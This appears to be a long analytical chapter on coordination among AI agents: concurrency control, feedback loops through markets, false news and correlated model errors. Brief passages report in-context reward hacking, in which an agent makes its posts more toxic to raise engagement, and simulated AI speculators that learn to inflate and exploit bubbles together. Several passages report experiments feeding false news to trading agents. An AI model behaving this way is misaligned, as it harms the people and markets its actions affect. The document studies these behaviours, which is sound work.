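Programmers usually avoid overwriting each other's work by giving each person a copy of the project and merging the copies afterwards, most often with a program called Git. Agents can do the same. Each agent with its own copy can work without disturbing the others, and Git reports a conflict if two of them changed the same lines.

Git compares text, so it doesn't detect the problem when one agent deletes a definition and another starts to use it. Separate copies wouldn't have prevented the canary fault either. B's copy of the cluster would have contained the bad image, A's copy would have contained no canary, and the two sets of changes would have merged without a conflict. In any case, nobody can make a working copy of a live cluster or stock exchange and merge it back later.

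For code, however, the method does help. Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, had a manager agent divide a project among other agents, all of them using Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one version the agents shared a workspace, and the manager gave them different files and warned them not to interfere with each other. In the other, each agent had its own copy, and the manager merged the finished work. The scores, in percent, were as follows:

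| | One agent | Several agents, shared workspace | Several agents, separate copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench (reproducing research papers) | 57.2 | 55.5 | 63.3 |
| Commit0-Lite (writing software libraries) | 53.1 | 56.1 | 59.1 |

Yang and colleagues rightly cite the PaperBench scores as evidence that concurrency control affects how well agents do. The agents in the shared workspace already had separate files, so the 7.8 points gained from separate copies were in addition to any benefit from dividing up the writes. The Commit0-Lite scores are less dramatic, since several agents in a shared workspace still beat one agent. Geng and Neubig think this is because those projects make clear which files depend on which, while on PaperBench the manager has to work out a plan from the paper.

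The agents with separate copies took 15% longer than a single agent on PaperBench, at about twice the cost, and more than twice as long on Commit0-Lite, at about four times the cost. They worked in parallel, but the manager had to merge and test their work one piece at a time.

Merging also works poorly for shared writing, where keeping two incompatible paragraphs can do more harm than losing an update. In one S-Bus experiment, several agents wrote to the same text. All of the results contained contradictions when the system kept every contribution, compared with 85.6% when the last agent to save overwrote the others.

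### Telling the agent and letting it repair its plan

CoAgent, the system that Lyu and colleagues built, relies on something database programs can't do. An agent can look at a change, decide whether it matters, and redo only the part of its work that depended on the old value. The method has six steps:

1. Before the agents start, the system puts them in a fixed order. The outcome should match a run in that order.
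2. Every tool declares what it reads and writes. A tool that writes also comes with a way to reverse the write, if there is one.
3. When an agent reads something, it sees changes by agents earlier in the order but not by later ones.
4. Writes take effect immediately, so nobody waits.
5. If an earlier agent changes something that a later agent has already read, the later agent receives a notice with the new value. It decides whether its plan is affected and repairs what needs repairing.
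6. If a write arrives after one that should have followed it, the system reverses the later write, makes the earlier one and then restores the order. This step doesn't involve the model's judgment.

The fixed order prevents an endless exchange of notices. In the example with $x$ and $y$, suppose each task received a notice whenever the other changed its number. The first task would halve $x$, the second would respond by halving $y$, the first would halve $x$ again, and so on forever. With a fixed order, only the later task receives notices. It corrects $y$ once, and the run ends with $x = 4$ and $y = 2$.

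In the canary case, A came before B. When A repaired geo 15.7 seconds into this run, B received a notice, read the image again and changed the one setting that depended on it. B finished the correction 6.4 seconds after A's repair, and the run took 32.8 seconds, one second more than the uncoordinated run.

Lyu and colleagues then compared the methods on ten workloads. They took five tasks from a simulated office and five from cluster maintenance, and wrote a second task to conflict with each one. They ran every method ten times on every workload, using an inexpensive model, DeepSeek v4 flash. Tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, determine most of the cost.

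| Method | Canary case | Speed on ten workloads (one after the other = 1) | Tokens (one after the other = 1) | Problems on ten workloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One after the other | 50.2 s | 1 | 1 | None from overlap |
| Uncoordinated | 31.8 s, wrong result | About 1.5 | About 1 | Only 13% of trials passed |
| Locking | 53.1 s | 1.04 | Higher | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Validation and retry | 63.7 s | 0.93 | 1.83 | 0.95 restarts per trial |
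| CoAgent | 32.8 s | 1.4 | 1.15 | Agent misjudged a notice in 5 of 100 trials |

CoAgent kept most of the speed of the uncoordinated runs and nearly all of the correctness of running one task at a time. But its guarantee of a serializable result depends on the agents judging every notice correctly, and in 5 of 100 trials an agent wrongly decided that a notice didn't concern it. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. Each trial had only two tasks. If long runs each contained 20 such conflicts, and agents independently misjudged 5% of them, about 64% of those runs would contain at least one mistake. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to do better, which seems likely, but they didn't test it.

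Agents also need a way to repair damage done before a notice arrives. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) compared warnings with planning in nine scripted scenarios. One succeeded without coordination, four succeeded when the agents were warned about conflicts, and all nine succeeded when the order of the edits was planned beforehand. The warnings worked when one agent edited after another, but arrived too late when agents edited at the same time. CoAgent's notices can also arrive late, but they still help because an agent can't finish until it has dealt with them, and because most of the agents' actions are reversible. Planning avoids the problem, but only if the planner knows which files the agents will need.

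CoAgent also requires every tool to declare what it reads and writes, so its agents can't run arbitrary commands. A second agent builds the tools they need on request. Over 71 cluster maintenance tasks, it built 25 tools, 12 of which could write, and it found a way to undo the changes made by all 12. Cluster maintenance is a favorable case, though, because most of the work is changing settings that can be changed back.

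### Actions that nobody can take back

Reversing an action with a later one is called compensation. The database researchers Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed it in 1987 for long tasks that can't hold locks the whole time. It works well for a changed setting, but a sender can't take back an email or a completed payment. CoAgent doesn't allow such actions until every agent earlier in the order has finished.

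This would cause trouble in the thought experiment, because the news and trading tasks run all day. If the trading task came second, it couldn't place an order until the news task stopped in the evening. The firm could treat each article and each order as a separate short task. But then the system would protect only what happens within each short task, and an order may be based on an article the agent read an hour earlier.

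Some actions look reversible but aren't. The news task can retract an article, but people have already read it and perhaps traded on it. The trading task can sell shares it bought by mistake, but probably at a different price, and other traders see the sale. A developer might register publication as reversible because the publishing tool has a "retract" function, and the system would then let the agent publish before earlier tasks had finished. Stopping a run midway is difficult for the same reason, since the actions already taken may not be fully reversible.

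Mraz and colleagues want outside services to make this easier. They propose that services should:

- label every action with the task it belongs to, so that an agent's program can reverse all the effects of one task;
- let agents make tentative changes that take effect only after confirmation;
- accept changes that depend on a condition;
- state which actions are reversible, and how;
- offer cheap copies for agents to experiment on.

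These are proposals, and they suit some services better than others. A publishing system can easily hold an article as a draft until the other tasks have finished. An exchange has little reason to let a trader reserve shares at today's price and decide tomorrow, since the trader would then buy only if the price had gone up. Exchanges already accept one kind of conditional change, the limit order, which buys shares only at or below a stated price. The exchange checks the price at the moment of the trade, so there is no gap between checking and acting. But the limit covers only the price, so the order can still go through after the news report that prompted it turns out to be false.

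### Are coordination failures really concurrency failures?

Yang and colleagues argue more broadly that many failures blamed on poor communication between agents are really concurrency failures. They note that groups of agents fail on 41% to 86.7% of tasks across popular benchmarks. Cemri and colleagues (2025) attribute 36.9% of failures to "inter-agent misalignment", and Yang and colleagues trace these failures to stale reads and inconsistent information.

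Other researchers read the same study differently. Lyu and colleagues say only that the misalignment category includes agents that use the same resource without knowing about each other. Khan's paper on verified detection says the study documents a different kind of failure, such as an agent repeating a step or acting against its own reasoning. Concurrency failures are largely missing from the study, Khan argues, because benchmarks rarely make agents compete for the same data. Yet Khan's S-Bus paper cites the study as finding that consistency errors cause 23% to 31% of failures in one framework. The category is evidently too broad to settle the question.

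A better test of whether concurrency caused a failure is to run the same tasks one after another and see whether the failure goes away. Mraz and colleagues did this with four coding tasks. On the Django task, concurrency was the cause. The parts succeeded when run in sequence, but running them in parallel, with only the planned order of tasks enforced, introduced errors while taking about 40% less time. When a planner added the missing dependencies, the parallel run succeeded and was 1.23 times as fast as the sequence, though the planner had the failed attempt to learn from. On two of the other tasks, the planners had too little information about the bug and produced faulty plans whether or not the agents ran in parallel.

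Geng and Neubig's results also include a planning failure that better concurrency control would not have prevented. They ran their system twice on the same software library, with separate copies both times. The code passed 34.3% of the tests in one run and 8.7% in the other, mainly because the manager in the lower-scoring run never assigned anyone to the most important file. A single agent's code passed 17.4%.

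Concurrency failures are real, and better models alone won't remove them, but nobody has shown that they make up most coordination failures. Studies of remedies can't be used to estimate the share, because researchers choose their workloads to produce conflicts. Lyu and colleagues wrote the colliding tasks themselves because the original benchmarks contained none. Khan found stale reads in 1%, 35% and 100% of sessions on three workloads, but designed the first and last to give extreme results. *Read Boundaries in Agent Memory* (2026) comes closer to ordinary use. It simulated a steady stream of requests to an agent's memory while the memory was changing, and 1.66% of the requests returned contradictory versions. The rate was 2.36% when the changes came in bursts.

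How often agents conflict also determines which remedy is worth using. In Khan's tests, a form of validation used only about 8% more tokens on one workload and no measurable extra on the others, while locking used up to 1.6 times as many with one company's model and 2.3 times as many with another's. Validation added far more overhead in tests by Lyu and colleagues, where tasks had to restart almost once per trial. A firm whose agents rarely touch the same things could therefore use validation and accept an occasional retry.

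A firm needs a way to detect collisions to measure its own collision rate. Khan precisely defined four kinds: acting on a value that has changed, choosing a tool that is no longer available, building on another agent's work after that agent has withdrawn it, and having tool calls take effect in the wrong order. A computer-checked proof shows that his detector reports every case that meets the definitions and nothing else. The proof assumes that a model always gives the same output for the same input, but deployed models generally don't. The detector also needs a complete record of what each agent read and wrote, and when.

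## Errors that return to the agent as evidence

Khan's detector looks for agents that act on outdated or withdrawn information. It would not flag an agent that reads a correct, up-to-date share price, even if the agent's own article had just pushed that price up. But if the agent takes the rise as a sign that the article was right, it is treating an effect of the article as evidence for whatever the article says, including any mistakes.

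An agent is in a feedback loop when its output changes the world and returns to it as input. Many feedback loops are useful. For example, a coding agent runs its program and reads the error message, which helps it find its mistake. A loop does harm when a mistake produces a result that looks like success.

*Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on how to organize agents' work, sets two conditions for relying on feedback. The evidence must be admissible, for example because it matches the current state of the world, and the agent must have good reason to trust the environment that produced it. The share price would meet both conditions, since it is current and comes from a real exchange, but the agent would still not know why the price had moved.

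### Repeated, inherited and returning errors

The same misreading can do harm in several ways, and only the last of these is a feedback loop:

- The news task misreads the same kind of footnote in ten company reports and publishes ten wrong articles. The first article doesn't make the tenth any worse.
- The news task gives a wrong profit figure to the main agent, which passes it to the trading task, which buys shares. The error travels down a chain and ends as a bad trade.
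- The purchase raises the share price, and the news task treats the rise as support for the wrong figure. The next article can then be more wrong than the first.

Chains can also do serious damage. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of security risks, warns that small mistakes can accumulate over a long task and make the outcome unsafe. If each step has a 1% chance of a new mistake, a 100-step task has a 63% chance of containing at least one. In a loop, by contrast, a single mistake can grow even if every later step is reasonable given what the agent knows.

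A developer can test for a feedback loop by hiding the result from the agent. If the error stops growing once the news task no longer receives prices, the prices were feeding the error back to the agent.

### An article that seems to confirm itself

In the thought experiment, a loop might run as follows:

1. A company reports a profit of $12 million, of which $5 million came from selling a warehouse. The news task overlooks the sale and publishes an article about a fast-growing business.
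2. Readers buy the shares, and the price rises.
3. The trading task reads the article, sees the rise and buys too. The price rises again.
4. The news task checks the price and concludes that other investors have independently reached the same view. It publishes a more confident article, and readers buy again.

An agent doing one thing at a time could make the same mistake, but parallel sub-agents make it harder to notice. The trading task has no information that the article rests on a misreading, and the news task has none that the firm's own order caused part of the rise.

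The mistake in step 4 is double counting. Suppose the agent starts with even odds of fast growth. Its reading of the report favors fast growth 3 to 1, and a price rise would normally favor it 3 to 1 as well. If the two signals are independent, the odds multiply to 9 to 1, or 90%. If the article caused the rise, the rise adds no evidence, and the odds stay at 3 to 1, or 75%.

In symbols, let $H$ be the claim that the business is growing fast, $R$ the agent's reading of the report, which it then publishes, and $M$ the price rise that follows. The odds are

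$$\frac{P(H\mid R,M)}{P(\neg H\mid R,M)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(R\mid H)}{P(R\mid \neg H)}\times\frac{P(M\mid R,H)}{P(M\mid R,\neg H)}$$

The last fraction compares the probability that the price would rise after the article if the claim is true with the probability if it is false. If readers buy after any favorable article, the two probabilities are equal and the fraction is 1.

Some readers will check the report for themselves, so the price contains a little new information. If it rises after 90% of true articles and 60% of false ones, the fraction is 1.5 and the odds become 4.5 to 1. If the price doesn't rise, that is evidence against the article, and the odds fall to 3 to 4. The agent should therefore compare the price move with the move its own article would have caused whether or not it was true.

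Without that comparison, the agent quickly becomes overconfident. If it counted five rises in a row as five new signals, it would reach odds of 729 to 1, when the evidence supports 3 to 1 at most. Even 3 to 1 is too high here, because the agent misread the report.

### How large the error can get

A simple model shows how the error itself can grow. Let $e$ be the percentage by which the agent initially overestimates the company's value. The loop gain $g$ is the fraction of an error that comes back after one pass round the loop. The first pass adds $ge$, the second adds $g$ times that, or $g^2e$, and so on. After $n$ passes the total is

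$$e(1+g+g^2+\dots+g^n)=e\,\frac{1-g^{n+1}}{1-g}$$

for any gain other than 1. When $g$ is between 0 and 1, the additions shrink and the total tends to $e/(1-g)$. When $g$ is 1 or more, each addition is at least as large as the one before, so the total grows without limit. With an initial error of 1%, some illustrative values are:

| Loop gain | Error after five passes | Eventual error |
|---|---|---|
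| 0.3 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 0.8 | 3.7% | 5% |
| 1 | 6% | No limit |
| 1.2 | 9.9% | No limit |

Suppose one pass takes two minutes and a person needs ten minutes to notice and react. The person intervenes after five passes. By then, with a gain of 0.8, the error has reached almost three quarters of its eventual size. If a pass took 20 minutes, the same person would intervene before the first one was complete.

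The gain is the product of the links in the loop. If an article that overstates a company's value by 1% raises the price by 0.5%, and the agent raises its own estimate by 80% of any price rise, the gain is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the article has very few readers, the first link is almost zero, and so is the gain. If the agent ignores price moves after its own articles, the second link is zero, which makes the gain zero too.

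A publication can move prices sharply even when it contains no news. On 22 February 2026, Citrini Research published an essay set in an imagined 2028 in which AI agents put large numbers of people out of work. Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026) reports that the Dow Jones share index fell 1.7% the next day, with losses concentrated in the sectors the essay described. PYMNTS's *AI Disruption Debate Roils Markets and Refocuses Risk* (2026) reports that the firm's founder, James van Geelen, hadn't expected such a reaction. Uncertainty about tariffs also played a part, and van Geelen thought the essay had mainly given already nervous investors something to focus on. If people can't say even with hindsight how much of the fall the essay caused, an agent will struggle to work out how much of a price move to discount as the effect of a publication.

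In the model, the gain stays constant and nobody outside the loop corrects the error. In practice, the gain falls when buyers run out of money or readers lose interest, so no price rises forever, and it increases when more people notice the trend and follow it.

### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a slower loop of the same kind in machine learning. A prediction is performative when it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Share prices are another example, since predictions of them drive trading. Developers usually retrain their model when the data changes, but the new model changes the data again.

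Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles down if two sensitivities, multiplied together, come to less than 1. One is how far the data shift when the model changes, which they call $\varepsilon$. The other is a limit on how far the best model shifts when the data change, written $\beta/\gamma$. The condition is

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\beta}{\gamma}<1$$

The product plays the same role as the loop gain, since each round of retraining changes the model by at most that fraction of the previous change. The proof also requires that the measure of error be smooth and that one model be clearly best for any set of data. Without these conditions, retraining can swing back and forth forever.

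One of their examples, a biased coin, gives exactly the series from the simple model. In a simplified version, the coin lands heads with probability $\frac{1}{2}+\mu$ when nobody makes a forecast. A forecast of $\frac{1}{2}+\theta$ adds $\varepsilon\theta$ to that probability. A forecaster who starts at $\theta=0$ and repeatedly updates on the results moves to $\mu$, then to $\mu+\varepsilon\mu$, and gradually approaches $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$.

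With the invented values $\mu=0.2$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$, the coin would land heads 70% of the time without a forecast. The forecaster ends up predicting about 77%, and the coin then lands heads about 77% of the time. Comparing the forecasts with the results would reveal no error, even though the forecasts added the extra seven percentage points. The news task's predictions could look equally accurate while its articles were moving the prices.

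Rewarding accuracy can make this worse. With the same values, the forecast that minimizes the average squared error is 90%, which makes the coin land heads 80% of the time. The forecast is ten points too high, but the score improves because the coin has become much more predictable. A firm that scored its news task on how often its predictions came true could likewise reward articles that push prices harder.

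The theorem covers models that developers retrain, but an agent in a market can keep the same model all day and change only its context. For language models that learn from their own output, the review *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) reports that retraining still converges if a small enough share of the new training data comes from earlier versions. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) connects this stability with the worry about "model collapse", in which text generated by models gradually degrades later models trained on it.

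### Loops through an agent's own history

Language models can get into feedback loops without any retraining, because their earlier outputs return to them in the context. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that tries to increase engagement on Twitter. It reads its earlier posts and makes the next ones more controversial, which raises engagement but also toxicity. This loop runs through the outside world, but it is driven by a badly chosen goal rather than a false belief, since the agent is right that controversial posts get more engagement.

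Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested a feedback loop that stays inside the model's context in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. They replaced the models' earlier answers with a history in which a chosen share of the answers was wrong. They scored each update separately, so starting from a wrong total didn't count as a new mistake. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at the hundredth turn.

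Larger models coped better with a long history but not with a history full of errors. Even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, among the largest openly available models at the time, became less accurate. Versions of Qwen3 that reason before they answer stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. The task was adding up numbers, which is very different from running a business, but Sinha and colleagues also report this effect of earlier errors in agents doing simulated web shopping and household tasks.

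A similar loop can make a small model repeat an action that has just failed. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested six models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, far smaller than those in most commercial agents. The models had four possible actions, and their average probability of choosing the failed one rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% after it, even though the context now contained an error message. Most of this increase came from the call's text appearing again in the context, since 83% of the increase remained when a neutral message replaced the error.

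*Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) also found that a language model solving a physical puzzle succeeded less often in conditions where it more often repeated a sequence of three or more actions (a correlation of −0.69). Somewhat noisier observations may have helped by breaking up the repetition, though the correlation alone doesn't establish this.

Not all of the remedies for these internal loops work in a market. Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier turns from the context reduced the effect of past errors. But if the news task's context no longer shows that it published an article, the price rise will look even more like independent evidence. Reasoning models that aren't influenced by their own earlier answers are no safer, because a share price doesn't look like an earlier answer.

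Gumaan found that replacing the text of a failed call with a short description of the failure removed 76% of the unwanted effect, a remedy that might suit both cases. Deleting the failed attempt instead made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because the model faced the same context as before and made the same choice. An agent in a market could keep a similar short record of what it published and when, without rereading its own confident prose, though these studies did not test that use.

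### The flash crash of May 2010

Automated traders got into a feedback loop long before language models. At about 2:40 p.m. on 6 May 2010, US share indices dropped 9% and lost more than a trillion dollars within 30 minutes (MIT Sloan Management Review, *Can High-Frequency Trading Drive the Stock Market Off a Cliff?*). Prices then recovered most of the loss within minutes.

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010) is the official account by the staffs of the two US market regulators. A large trader was using an automated program to sell $4.1 billion of E-mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 index. The program set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then traded them back and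 forth among themselves. In one 14-second stretch, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Many other firms withdrew from the market, leaving few buyers, and some individual shares traded at absurd prices.

The program used trading volume as a sign of how much the market could absorb, but its own sales had helped to create that volume. Suppose, as a simplification, that each contract it sells changes hands $k$ times in the next minute. The program then sells another $0.09k$ contracts for each one it sold, and this number is the loop gain. If $k$ is 1, the gain is 0.09 and the loop adds few sales. If $k$ is 12, the gain is 1.08, so each round of sales triggers a larger one. The same rule can therefore be safe on an ordinary day but dangerous when other computers start trading the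 same contracts back and forth. The official report warned that heavy trading in a volatile market doesn't reliably show that the market can absorb large orders.

Researchers still dispute the cause. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined records of individual trades and found that high-frequency traders didn't change their trading pattern when prices fell. A 2014 version of the paper concluded that these traders didn't cause the crash but contributed to it by getting their trades in ahead of slower participants. Kirilenko worked at one of the two regulators when the research began, so the paper isn't a fully independent check on the official account. The regulators themselves took no position on their staffs' findings.

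Another explanation emerged in 2015, when US prosecutors accused the London trader Navinder Singh Sarao of contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to this practice, known as spoofing, but the plea doesn't establish how much of the fall he caused. The loop between volume and sales could explain how the fall accelerated, but it doesn't explain what started it. The two explanations are compatible, because fake orders could have added to the selling pressure while the loop amplified it.

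### Speculators who profit from the loop

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2026) describes a model market with three groups of traders, one of which exploits a feedback loop. Positive-feedback investors buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. Arbitrageurs trade against prices that look wrong, but face limits on how much they can trade. A few informed speculators can buy together to start a rise, wait for the positive-feedback investors to push the price further, and then sell to them.

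Human speculators would find this hard to coordinate. Once the bubble is large, each has a reason to sell before the others, and if no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish somebody who broke the plan. Yet simulated AI speculators, which learned by trial and error and could plan ahead, found such strategies without communicating, by using price levels as signals. They settled on creating and exploiting bubbles when the price-chasers reacted strongly to price moves.

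In slides for a European Central Bank conference, Goldstein (2026) contrasts this with an earlier experiment on simpler learning programs that couldn't plan ahead. Those programs also learned to earn unusually high profits together, but by trading less aggressively against one another. The ability to plan made prices more volatile and led to crash-like reversals. These are simulated programs built to seek profit, not language models that have misread a report, so the results don't show how likely the accident in the thought experiment is. They do suggest that speculators might take advantage of it, since an agent's mistaken article can start the price rise that they would otherwise have had to pay for themselves.

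### Will other traders correct the error?

Traders who read the company's report properly can sell the overpriced shares and bring the price back down. If they cancel a fraction $c$ of each price rise, the loop gain falls from $g$ to $g(1-c)$. Suppose the gain would be 1.2 without them. If they cancel half of each rise, the gain falls to 0.6 and a 1% error levels off at 2.5%. If they cancel only a tenth, the gain is 1.08 and the error keeps growing, but more slowly.

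The market is likely to correct a wrong price when the facts are easy to check and many well-funded traders are watching. Dozens of analysts following a large company would probably spot the warehouse sale in its report within minutes. But for a small company that hardly anyone follows, the agent's article might be the only thing most buyers read. Traders also need enough money to keep betting against a price that may rise further before it falls. In the flash crash, firms that might have bought at the low prices withdrew instead. Prices soon recovered, but too late to help people who had already sold near the bottom.

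Knowing the true value doesn't ensure that traders correct the price either. The speculators in Dou's model know it, but they buy into the bubble because that pays better than trading against it. If the gain is 0.8 and followers add 30% to each price move, the gain rises to 1.04, and an error that would have levelled off keeps growing.

The kind of program an agent trades against also matters. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, an article by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues on the ECB's website, describes a simulation in which investors had to decide whether to pull their money out of a fund. Programs that learned by trial and error all withdrew, even when the economy was strong enough that they had no reason to. Language models never withdrew in a strong economy, but they were unpredictable when conditions were middling. The article attributes the excessive withdrawals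 to a "hot stove effect", in which each loss during training made staying invested look worse. A program that then stays invested less often has fewer chances to learn that it was too cautious.

Zheng (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained trading programs to act as herd-followers, manipulators or rational traders, and tested them on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. Herd-following was associated with the most frequent but shortest periods of market stress, and manipulation with the fewest but longest. This was a pilot meant to suggest hypotheses, so it provides little evidence of how often real traders correct or amplify an error.

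AI trading may also make errors harder to correct. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, argues that AI agents may come to understand how people behave while people can't understand the agents, which could make prices harder to interpret. Other traders would then struggle to tell whether a price rise reflects real news or one agent's mistake. This argument is theoretical and depends on agents being much harder to understand than today's trading firms, which are not very transparent themselves.

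Even when other traders correct the price, the agent may keep its false belief. If it counted the earlier rise as confirmation, it may see the fall as a chance to buy more shares cheaply. The agent can check its belief better against evidence it couldn't have influenced, such as the company's report. The report includes the $5 million warehouse sale, so rereading it would correct the error unless the agent overlooks the sale again.

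## False news, and many agents making the same mistake

In the warehouse example, the agent's false belief came from its own misreading, and other traders had a chance to correct the price. A false statement in a news feed or a social media post can also mislead an agent. If the other traders use agents that run on the same model and read the same feed, those agents will probably make the same mistake instead of correcting the price.

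### Believing, repeating and erring together

Worries about AI and fake news in markets usually run three failures together:

- An agent believes a false report when it treats the report as true in choosing its next action. For example, the trading task reads that a company's chief executive has been arrested and sells the shares. The firm bears most of the loss.
- An agent passes on a false report when it repeats the report to others. If the news task publishes the arrest story, its readers may lose money even if the firm never trades.
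- Many agents make one mistake at once when they share a model or a source. They don't need to exchange any messages, and the report doesn't even have to be false, since they could all misread the same accurate one.

Checking a report before acting on it helps with the first failure, and checking it before publishing helps with the second. Neither check helps much with the third if every agent checks in the same way and gets the same wrong answer.

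In the thought experiment, one false report could cause all three. Once the news task has published the arrest story, the trading task can find it in both the original post and the firm's own article. If the trading task treats these as two sources, it is double counting again, and the false report could seem confirmed.

### Three false reports that moved prices

On Sunday 7 September 2008, a six-year-old article about United Airlines' 2002 bankruptcy appeared among the most-viewed business stories on the *South Florida Sun-Sentinel*'s website. Tribune, which owned the newspaper, said a single visit in the early hours, when traffic was low, had been enough to put it there. The page didn't show the original date, and Google's software indexed it as new. On Monday morning, an employee of an investment newsletter found the article in a search and posted a summary to Bloomberg's terminals, which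 many traders watch.

Shares in United's parent company fell by as much as 76% within minutes, from about $12 to about $3, before the Nasdaq exchange halted trading. They ended the day 11.2% down, even though it was clear by then that the story was old. *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2011) found that the shares took about a week to return to the level its pricing model predicted. Software promoted the article and gave it the wrong date, but a person passed it on to traders. It isn't publicly known how much of the selling came from trading programs.

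At about 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report falsely that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 fell by about 1% in about three minutes, losing some $136 billion in market value, and recovered within minutes of the denials. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, attribute the fall to automated systems that traded on the headline before anybody checked it. The speed makes this plausible, but human traders can also sell within three minutes, and there is no official breakdown of who sold, unlike for the flash crash of 2010.

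The third case began on the morning of 7 April 2025, while share prices were falling because of new US tariffs. A television interviewer asked Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, whether the president would consider a 90-day pause in the tariffs, and Hassett answered that the president would decide. Shortly after 10:10 a.m., accounts on X claimed he had said that a pause was under consideration for every country except China. CNBC showed the claim in an on-screen banner, and Reuters published it at 10:19, citing CNBC. The S&P 500, which had been down as much as 4.7% that morning, jumped to a gain of 3.4%, fell back when the White House called the report fake, and closed down 0.2%.

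People passed on this report at almost every publicly known step. Trading programs may well have made the jump faster or larger, but nobody outside the exchanges and trading firms can tell by how much.

The 2025 case also shows how hard it is to check news quickly. An agent required to find two apparently independent sources would have accepted the headline, because both CNBC and Reuters carried it. An agent that judged whether the report was plausible might reasonably have accepted it too, since the president announced a real 90-day pause two days later.

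### A hundred agents that err together

Suppose 100 trading agents each misjudge 5% of the reports they read. The harm they do depends on whether they misjudge the same reports. The table compares agents that err independently with agents that always err together.

| For any one report | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of agents that err | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that no agent errs | 0.6% | 95% |
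| Chance that at least 20 err | About 1 in 10 million | 5% |
| Chance that all 100 err | Practically zero | 5% |

If each agent that errs sells 300 shares, the agents sell 1,500 shares on average, whether their errors are independent or shared. Independent agents sell roughly that number each time, and the market can absorb it. Agents with shared errors usually sell nothing but occasionally sell 30,000 shares at once. A developer who tests the agents one at a time will measure an error rate of 5% in both cases, and so can't detect the difference.

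Real agents fall somewhere in between. Let $n$ be the number of agents, $p$ the probability that each errs, and $\rho$ the correlation between the errors of any two agents, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for shared ones. The average number of errors is always $np$, but its standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically strays from that average, is

$$\sqrt{np(1-p)\,\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big)}$$

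For the 100 agents, this is 2.2 when $\rho=0$, 7.2 when $\rho=0.1$ and 21.8 when $\rho=1$. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 more than triples the spread. Another way to put this is that the group is worth only

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent agents, which for $\rho=0.1$ is about nine.

One study that Wang and Saxena cite compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options per question, random wrong guesses would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when the models came from different companies. Another study found that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7 in the formula above.

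Published trading agents also tend to use similar models and inputs. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs and found that 12 used models from the GPT-4 family and 14 read news. None of the papers described an agent that both records where a report came from and confirms it with another source. Some of the released code now supports newer models, but these don't necessarily err more independently.

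Shared errors also matter inside a single firm. Suppose a main agent asks three sub-agents to check a report and follows the majority. If each sub-agent is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 0.7% of the time. If all three run on the same model and read the same feed, the majority may be wrong almost as often as a single sub-agent.

### How trading agents respond to false news

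Researchers have fed false news to trading agents in three sets of experiments. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) compared two designs. An adaptive agent decides for itself which tool to use next, so anything it reads can change what it does. A procedural agent always analyses the market, then makes a decision, then places the order. Each agent started with $5,000 and could trade about 100 large US technology and other shares from the NASDAQ-100 index. They traded for one month at historical prices, without fees.

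| | Adaptive, no added news | Adaptive, genuine news | Adaptive, false news | Procedural, false news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return over the month | 7.8% | 11.6% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Largest fall from a peak | 2.3% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| Share of money invested, on average | 75% | 84% | 69% | 27% |
| Share of portfolio in the largest holding, on average | 26% | 43% | 41% | 13% |

False news lowered the adaptive agent's return by 6.3 percentage points, or about $317, compared with genuine news, although the agent still made a profit. It put a lot of its money into a single share with both false and genuine news, so the false reports don't explain that risk.

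The procedural agent appears to have coped better, but it kept almost three quarters of its money in cash, which limits losses from any cause. There was also no procedural agent that read genuine news, so we can't tell how much the false news cost. Yan and colleagues conclude that the fixed procedure limited the damage without making the agent any better at recognizing misinformation. That can still be useful to a firm, just as a spending limit is useful even if it doesn't improve anyone's judgment.

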